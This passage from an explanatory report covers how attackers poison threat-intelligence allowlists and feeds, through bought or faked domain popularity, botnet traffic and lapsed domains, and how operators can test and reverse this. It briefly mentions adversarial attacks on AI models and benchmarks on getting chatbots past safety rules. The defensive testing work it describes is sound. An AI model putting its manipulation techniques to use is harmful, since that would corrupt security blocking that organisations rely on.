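Many security companies fill their allowlists with popular websites because they assume well-known sites are safe, but this leaves out most of the sites that need protection. Liu and colleagues combined several public rankings and found that they covered only about 38 per cent of the main domains in the complaints. Extending the lists from one million sites to five or ten million would protect more harmless sites but also exempt many more malicious ones.

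Attackers can also buy or fake popularity. Le Pochat, Van Goethem and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Tranco* with their own harmless domains. A single forged page visit was enough to get a domain into Alexa's top million, then the most widely used ranking in security research. They also got a domain onto the Majestic ranking by buying about $500 worth of links from other websites, and it stayed there for more than two months after they stopped paying.

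Majestic's ranked list already included 2,162 domains that Google considered dangerous, only 0.22 per cent of the total. But at the time, Quad9, a service that blocks harmful domains, exempted every domain on the list. A malicious domain on the list could therefore remain unblocked for all of Quad9's users.

The researchers responded by building Tranco, which combines several rankings and averages them over 30 days. They estimate that reaching a given position in Tranco takes at least four times as much effort as on the existing lists. This helps against brief manipulation, but the existing lists take so little effort to manipulate that four times as much is still not much.

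An attacker with enough machines doesn't have to buy anything. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that in late 2025, domains used to control Aisuru, a network of hundreds of thousands of hacked devices, rose to the top of Cloudflare's popularity ranking. The ranking counted requests to Cloudflare's DNS service, and the hacked devices made a huge number of them. Cloudflare's chief executive thought the attackers might be trying to influence the ranking but were also attacking the DNS service. Cloudflare's ranking is one of Tranco's five sources, though KrebsOnSecurity doesn't report whether any of the domains got into Tranco.

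An attacker can also take over a domain ranking that someone else earned. Bayer, Maroofi and colleagues report in *Building a Resilient Domain Whitelist to Enhance Phishing Blocklist Accuracy* that 465 of the top 500,000 domains on Tranco had no owner in May 2023 and were open to misuse. Anyone who registered one could have inherited its place on every allowlist that copied the ranking.

Bayer and colleagues built an allowlist from evidence of ownership instead, such as shared name servers, security certificates and the results of legal disputes over domains. They rejected the company name in a domain's registration record as evidence because attackers could get around that check. Their list has only 17,215 entries, mostly connected to about 300 well-known brands, so it is harder to manipulate but protects few small organisations.

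Even reliable evidence of ownership doesn't prove that a site is safe. Liu and colleagues tested a system that searches the web for trustworthy evidence that a blocked domain is legitimate. It found such evidence for 6,571 of 15 million detected domains. Researchers confirmed 4,338 as false positives, but 2,051 were legitimate sites that hackers had compromised, and the system was wrong about the other 182. If the system had automatically unblocked all 6,571, nearly a third of them would have been compromised sites.

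MISP's warning lists offer a more cautious approach. They contain well-known items that often cause false positives, including popular websites and Amazon's cloud address ranges. MISP can show a warning beside a matching indicator and leave the decision to an analyst, or it can filter out matches when another program requests data. Filtering is riskier because an attacker can rent a server within a listed address range, and a subscriber's firewall might then never receive the indicator for that server.

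Frick's method avoids this problem by sending any suspicious item on the allowlist to an analyst to investigate. The allowlist still prevents an automatic block.

### Undoing a bad batch

Some planted entries will get past all these controls, so an operator needs a quick way to remove them. GitHub imports reports from a shared collection run by the Open Source Security Foundation. GitHub records which change to the collection produced each advisory and can withdraw everything from one import in a single step. If staff find one false advisory, they can trace its origin and look for others that arrived with it.

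Provenance also lets the importer discard GitHub's own reports when they come back. These reports made up more than half of the new npm reports entering the shared collection each month.

Withdrawing a batch also removes its correct entries. If an import contains the 50 costly planted items and 10 real threats, leaving it in place could cost $5 million, while removing it could cost $20,000 until somebody restores the 10 real entries. Removing everything first is clearly better here, but it might not be for a batch with one inexpensive mistake and 1,000 real threats.

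An attacker can make the bad entries harder to remove by spreading them across many imports. The operator then needs to search by contributor as well as by batch. Both searches would fail against an attack like the Tor relay campaign, in which many honest organisations reported forged packets, unless the provenance included the original sensor records.

Fast reversal also depends on somebody noticing the mistake. If a wrongful block costs $1,000 a day and nobody reports it for 120 days, it costs $120,000 before removal begins. Cutting the removal time from three days to three minutes would save only about $3,000. GitHub describes how its reversal system works but doesn't report having used it against an attack.

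Finally, the correction has to reach every firewall that acted on the entry. A subscriber that copies addresses into firewall rules without recording their source may keep blocking them long after the feed has withdrawn them. Each rule needs a reference to the feed entry and import that created it, so the subscriber's system can remove the rule when the feed corrects the mistake.

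## Testing a scoring system against manipulation

To find out whether an attacker could get past careful thresholds, an allowlist and limits on new blocks, an operator has to attack a copy of the system and measure what happens. Everyday accuracy figures are not enough, because most of the entries behind them come from honest sources.

The test copy needs to include everything between the incoming evidence and the firewall: the feed importers, the programs that extract indicators, the scoring formula, the allowlist, the enforcement threshold and the process for withdrawing entries. Testing the formula alone would miss an attacker who gets a malicious domain onto the allowlist.

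### Keeping test entries out of real feeds

The copy must not be able to send anything out. The tester turns off exports to other platforms and automatic sighting reports, and replaces lookups on outside services with stored answers, because a lookup can reveal an indicator to a company that shares its data. Kaspersky's 2010 experiment showed how far a harmless test entry can spread.

As a second precaution, every planted indicator should be one that nobody else uses. Internet standards reserve three blocks of 256 addresses for documentation, including the one containing 203.0.113.7, and also reserve the domain endings .example and .test. If an entry using one of these leaked out of the test, it would block nothing of value.

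Many systems discard reserved addresses before scoring, and a tester who didn't notice would wrongly conclude that the system had resisted every attack. The tester can turn off that filter in the test copy or use addresses and domains that the organisation owns. Owned domains also have real registration and DNS records, which some scoring systems consider. For files, the tester can write a small harmless program, whose hash will be unique.

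Blocking any of these items would do little harm, so the test also needs stand-ins for important services. The tester can edit the copy's records so that a domain they own appears to have the same visit history as the payroll provider.

### Stating the attacker's aim and access

A test needs a more specific statement than "Can somebody manipulate the score?", such as "An attacker with three reporting accounts, 40 hours and no knowledge of the weights wants to get a supplier's domain blocked for at least a day." This specifies the attacker's aim, access, knowledge and time, so the tester can tell whether the attack succeeded.

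Jin and Shin wrote a threat model for ARBITRA, their system for extracting attack techniques from reports. Their attacker wants the system to accept techniques that the evidence doesn't support or to miss real ones. The attacker can change a report's text before the system reads it, and knows what the system does but not its instructions or how its developers trained it. The incident and the correct answers stay the same, so any change in the output must come from the altered text.

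In the 2018 Olympic Destroyer attack, the attackers made their malware resemble the work of another hacking group, which could lead analysts to blame the wrong group. Similar errors also arise without an attacker, for instance when someone combines reports on unrelated incidents. A test therefore has to measure how much worse the scoring system performs after an attack than before it.

### Fixing a clean baseline

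For the baseline, the tester replays a fixed period of past data, such as four weeks, through a copy of the scoring system and records every score and block. The copy needs a simulated clock so that scores decay as they would in real use. The tester adds nothing to the baseline data, but it may already contain indicators planted by someone else.

The tester should settle the definitions before seeing any results. *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Strada and Cimato, 2025) proposes a way to rate an organisation's whole threat-intelligence programme. It requires the organisation to fix the period, the data sources and the rules of evidence in advance, so that nobody can improve a rating by changing what it covers. The same rule would stop a tester from deciding afterwards that an embarrassing wrongful block was outside the test.

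Some checks don't require an attacker. Kekatos and colleagues designed their rule so that stronger evidence can never lower an item's status. The tester can check whether any scoring system behaves this way by adding genuine listings one at a time and seeing whether the score ever falls. The Amsterdam model would fail, because an extra listing on a weaker feed lowers the item's score. A system that passes isn't necessarily safe, because false evidence can't lower the score either.

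### Planting evidence at each entry point

The tester next repeats the replay with false evidence added, using one entry point at a time.

| Entry point | False evidence | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Network sensors | Log records of unanswered connection requests from a test address | Whether they raise the score or count as sightings |
| Abuse reports | The same accusation from 1, 2, 5 and 10 test accounts | How many accounts it takes to reach the threshold |
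| Sample collections | A harmless program that contacts a test domain | Whether the domain or the program's hash qualifies for blocking |
| Other feeds | One false entry, followed by copies on other simulated feeds | Whether the copies raise the score |
| Blogs and social media | An invented post that accuses a test domain | Whether the system accepts the accusation with high confidence |
| Corrections and allowlists | A false claim that a malicious item is safe | Whether the item stays blocked |

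If a language model extracts the indicators, the tester should run each post through it several times, because its output may vary between runs.

Later rounds should combine entry points. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide published by the US standards agency NIST, discusses attacks on models that take several kinds of input, such as text and images. Having the same information in two forms doesn't necessarily protect these models when an attacker alters only one. Defences designed for changes to one kind of input are also unlikely to withstand changes to several at once. Threat scores work differently, but a forged sensor record and a fake blog post could similarly support each other.

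### Letting the tester adapt

After the first round, the tester studies which attempts failed and changes the attack. If the system ignores reports from accounts less than 30 days old, the tester tries older accounts next. One tester might see only what an outsider could see, while another gets a full description of the defences. The difference between their results shows how much the system depends on keeping its defences secret.

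MITRE's ATLAS catalogue includes a small example from 2020. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks wanted to test a model that the company used to recognise malware's web traffic, so they built a stand-in with similar training data and performance. They repeatedly altered their test traffic and queried the stand-in until the traffic got past it. Testing on a stand-in is safe, but it can't show what the rest of the real system would have caught.

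Vassilev and colleagues recommend that researchers who propose a defence also try to break it. They note that this is difficult and slow, so evaluations are often less rigorous than they should be, and defences that look very strong often soon fail against new kinds of attack. The designers know where to look for weaknesses but have a reason to stop early, so it is worth adding a second tester with no stake in the result.

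A scoring system that has a detector for manipulated input still needs testing against manipulation. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting such input is equivalent to classifying it correctly, which is itself hard, so the tester has to try to fool the detector too. The operator should also reset the test copy after each attempt, or evidence from an earlier attack will help a later one.

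### Repeating the test after every change

A new feed may copy one that the system already uses, and a new weight may make evidence that is easy to produce decisive. Strada and Cimato found that replacing their weights with three other sets moved between 18 and 35 per cent of simulated programmes into a different class. When weights change, they recommend recalculating old results from the raw data or, if that isn't possible, calculating results with both the old and new weights for at least one overlapping period. An operator can similarly compare the old and new versions of a scoring system by running both on the same attacks.

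Changes that seem purely technical count too. Vassilev and colleagues warn that compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware can introduce weaknesses the original didn't have.

The operator should save every successful attack and rerun it after each change to the scoring system. This shows whether old weaknesses have come back, but finding new ones still requires a tester who adapts their attacks to the system.

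### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Score gained per unit of effort | (Score with false evidence − clean score) ÷ effort, in hours, dollars or accounts |
| Fewest controlled sources | The smallest number of accounts, sensors or feeds that can bring a harmless item to the enforcement threshold |
| Time above the threshold | How long a planted item's score stays high enough for blocking |
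| Wrongful blocks | Harmless items that the system blocks, counted separately for the clean and manipulated runs |
| Real threats lost to the defence | Malicious items that the system blocks without the defence but not with it |
| Time to reverse | The time from a correction until the last firewall stops blocking the item |

The score gained per unit of effort can be misleading by itself. If the system blocks addresses at a score of 80, raising one from 20 to 50 has no effect, while raising another from 79 to 80 gets it blocked. The tester should also report the total effort needed to reach the threshold. Both figures only estimate an attacker's effort, because the tester creates accounts for free and an attacker may have to buy them.

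A system that blocks almost nothing will make almost no wrongful blocks, even when attackers try to manipulate it, so the test also counts the real threats that the system misses.

### The Brier score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is a common way to check calibration:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the confidence score as a fraction, and o is 1 if the item was malicious and 0 if it was harmless. A lower result is better. A perfect system gets 0, and a system that gives every item 50 per cent gets 0.25.

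The overconfident feed in the first section gave 60 addresses a score of 90, and 45 of them were malicious. Each malicious address contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each harmless one contributes 0.9² = 0.81. The Brier score is (45 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81) ÷ 60 = 0.21. If the feed had given all 60 a score of 75, the percentage that were malicious, the result would have been 0.19. That is still above 0 because the Brier score also penalises a system for failing to separate malicious items from harmless ones.

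Planting one more harmless address with a confidence score of 90 raises the overall Brier score only from 0.21 to 0.22, although the Brier score for the planted items alone would be 0.81. The tester should therefore calculate the Brier score separately for the clean set, the manipulated set and the planted items.

The calculation makes sense only for scores meant as probabilities. Google's threat score includes severity and VirusTotal's result is a count, so a tester would first have to use past cases to work out how often each value proved correct.

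### A worked comparison of two counting methods

The figures in this example are invented. A scoring system uses three feeds. The operators of feeds A and C investigate addresses independently, while feed B copies everything from A a day later. A separate investigation has established which of the 300 listed addresses are malicious.

| Listed on | Malicious | Harmless | Listings | Independent sources |
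|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| C only | 60 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 98 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The tester compares a plain count of listings with a count of independent sources. Under both methods, a count of one gives a score of 60 and a count of two or more gives 90. The system blocks anything that scores 80 or higher.

The tester then gets 50 harmless addresses onto feed A, and feed B copies them the next day. Feed A withdraws them after ten days, and the firewalls update every four hours.

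| Measure | Plain count | Independent sources |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious addresses blocked | 178 | 98 |
| Wrongful blocks, clean | 22 | 2 |
| Wrongful blocks, manipulated | 72 | 2 |
| Fewest controlled feeds | 1 | 2 |
| Time above the threshold | 9 days | None |
| Time to reverse | Up to 4 hours | Nothing to reverse |
| Brier score, clean | 0.145 | 0.155 |
| Brier score, manipulated | 0.240 | 0.185 |

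On clean data, the plain count has the better Brier score and blocks 80 more real threats. Feed A is usually right, so counting its entries twice does little harm until somebody exploits it. Under attack, the plain count blocks all 50 planted addresses and has the worse Brier score.

The better method depends on the cost of each mistake. If a missed threat costs $2,000, the 80 lost by counting independent sources cost $160,000. With no attack, this method prevents 20 wrongful blocks, so it saves money only if each block would have cost more than $8,000. With the attack, it prevents 70, and the break-even cost falls to about $2,300 per block.

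An adaptive tester would then try to get around the better defence, the count of independent sources. Suppose it takes two hours to get a false entry onto A and ten hours to get one onto C. Under the plain count, the entry on A alone raises an unlisted address from 0 to 90, or 45 points an hour. Under the count of independent sources, that entry yields only 60 points, which isn't enough for a block. Reaching 90 requires entries on both A and C, which takes 12 hours, or 7.5 points an hour. In 100 hours, the tester can get 50 harmless addresses blocked under the plain count but only eight under the count of independent sources.

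This advantage depends on the system identifying that B copies A. If B's records don't name their source and the system treats B as an independent feed, the planted addresses score 90 under both methods. A fair test has to include copied records whose source is missing or false.

### What 60 failed attacks prove

Suppose the tester makes 60 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 5 per cent, each attempt would fail with a probability of 0.95, and all 60 would fail 0.95⁶⁰ of the time, or 4.6 per cent. So 60 failures can't rule out a success rate just below 5 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For n attempts without a success, the highest rate still consistent with the result is

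1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3 ÷ n when n is large.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A success rate of 5 per cent is high if an attacker can easily make many attempts. With 14 independent attempts, the attacker would have about a 51 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The attempts also have to be independent. Sixty fake posts that differ only in the name of the accused domain are closer to one attempt than to 60, because whatever stops one will probably stop the rest. An adaptive tester's attempts aren't independent either, because each builds on earlier ones. The tester could count a whole campaign as one attempt and start each campaign with a fresh copy of the system and the same budget, but running 60 campaigns would take a lot of work. Most operators will have to accept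 a weaker result and report how many attempts it is based on.

The calculation also covers only the kinds of attack that the tester tried, so it gives no limit on the success rate of any other kind.

### Common faults in tests

A test with a fixed set of attacks shows only whether the system can stop those attacks, which its designers may have seen while building the defence. Even a varied set can miss the system's particular weakness. This may have happened when Shafee and colleagues tuned fake posts against one classifier and then tried them on others.

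Another mistake is to take the correct answers from the feed being tested. In the invented example, the plain count blocks 250 addresses after the attack, all of which feed A lists. A tester who treated feed A's listings as the correct answers would conclude that every block was right, although only 178 of them (71 per cent) are malicious. Kekatos and colleagues had a related difficulty, since most of their matching hashes came from the collection that had supplied their samples.

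The correct answers used to check the scores should come from investigations that don't use the feeds being tested. This is easy for planted items, because the tester already knows what they are.

Some tests use random noise in place of an attacker. Strada and Cimato did this with intelligence programmes rather than indicators, and they weren't testing resistance to attack. They gave 100,000 imaginary programmes four random scores each, for the quality of the intelligence, its enrichment with context, its integration with other tools and its effect on operations. They combined the four using a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores so that one weak area sharply lowers the combined score, and compared the results with those of three other formulas.

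An ordinary weighted average ranked the programmes in much the same order, reversing only 10.7 per cent of pairs, and its scores typically differed by 6.5 points. But Strada and Cimato also constructed a case in which only the integration score differed. Raising that score from 20 to 60 adds 10 points to the ordinary average, 18 to the geometric mean, and 40 to a total defined as the lowest of the four scores.

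An attacker who could fake one of the four scores would look for a profile with a weak area, because under the geometric mean, faking an improvement there raises the overall score most. Testing random profiles shows how the formulas differ on average, but it does not include a search for the change that helps an attacker most.

Using random entries in a test can make an attack look easier to notice than a real one would be. Meier and colleagues filled their simulated dishonest feed with random addresses, some of which might have belonged to popular services. They point out that a real attacker could choose addresses that nobody uses, with little risk of discovery.

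Finally, the results should show the success rate for each entry point, because an overall average can hide a weak one. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts through each of the six entry points, and 12 succeed, all through abuse reports. The overall success rate is 2 per cent, but an attacker who uses abuse reports succeeds 12 per cent of the time. The results should also separate targets where a wrong score would do serious harm from ordinary ones.

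Vassilev and colleagues write that a system built only for accuracy tends to resist attacks less well, while one built to resist attacks may be less accurate. They recommend comparing defences by measuring such properties together and plotting them against each other. If one defence is more accurate and another is harder to manipulate, the operator has to choose between them.

### What NIST and MITRE ask for

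Neither NIST nor MITRE requires an operator to run this kind of test. NIST's guide is voluntary and explicitly sets no legal standard. Vassilev and colleagues published the current edition in March 2025, and NIST has since made small corrections. The guide classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, which is a good basis for the statement that opens a test. It doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, so it can't supply a pass mark.

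The guide also has no ready-made test for threat feeds. The public benchmarks it lists for generative AI cover things like getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, not scoring indicators. Across machine learning, according to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers' assumptions and methods differ so much that their results are often impossible to compare. An operator would have trouble comparing two vendors' claims of robustness unless both systems had been put through the same test.

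A tester can use ATLAS as a checklist when choosing attacks. Its techniques include poisoning a model's training data, flooding a system with junk to waste analysts' time, and testing an attack on an offline copy before using it.

The ATLAS catalogue now has monthly releases, and a recent project helped to develop, update or expand more than 45 techniques, according to MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026). A tester should therefore record which release a test used. Many of the additions concern language models and AI agents, and are relevant only if the scoring system uses them. Both works deal with AI, so they offer less help with a fixed formula such as MISP's, which an attacker can manipulate without attacking any model.

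Vassilev and colleagues also caution against relying on tests alone, because theoretical results suggest that for some kinds of AI systems, no test can prove that they are safe from every attack. They still consider testing before deployment worthwhile, because it can close off many routes of attack and make an attack too difficult for some would-be attackers.
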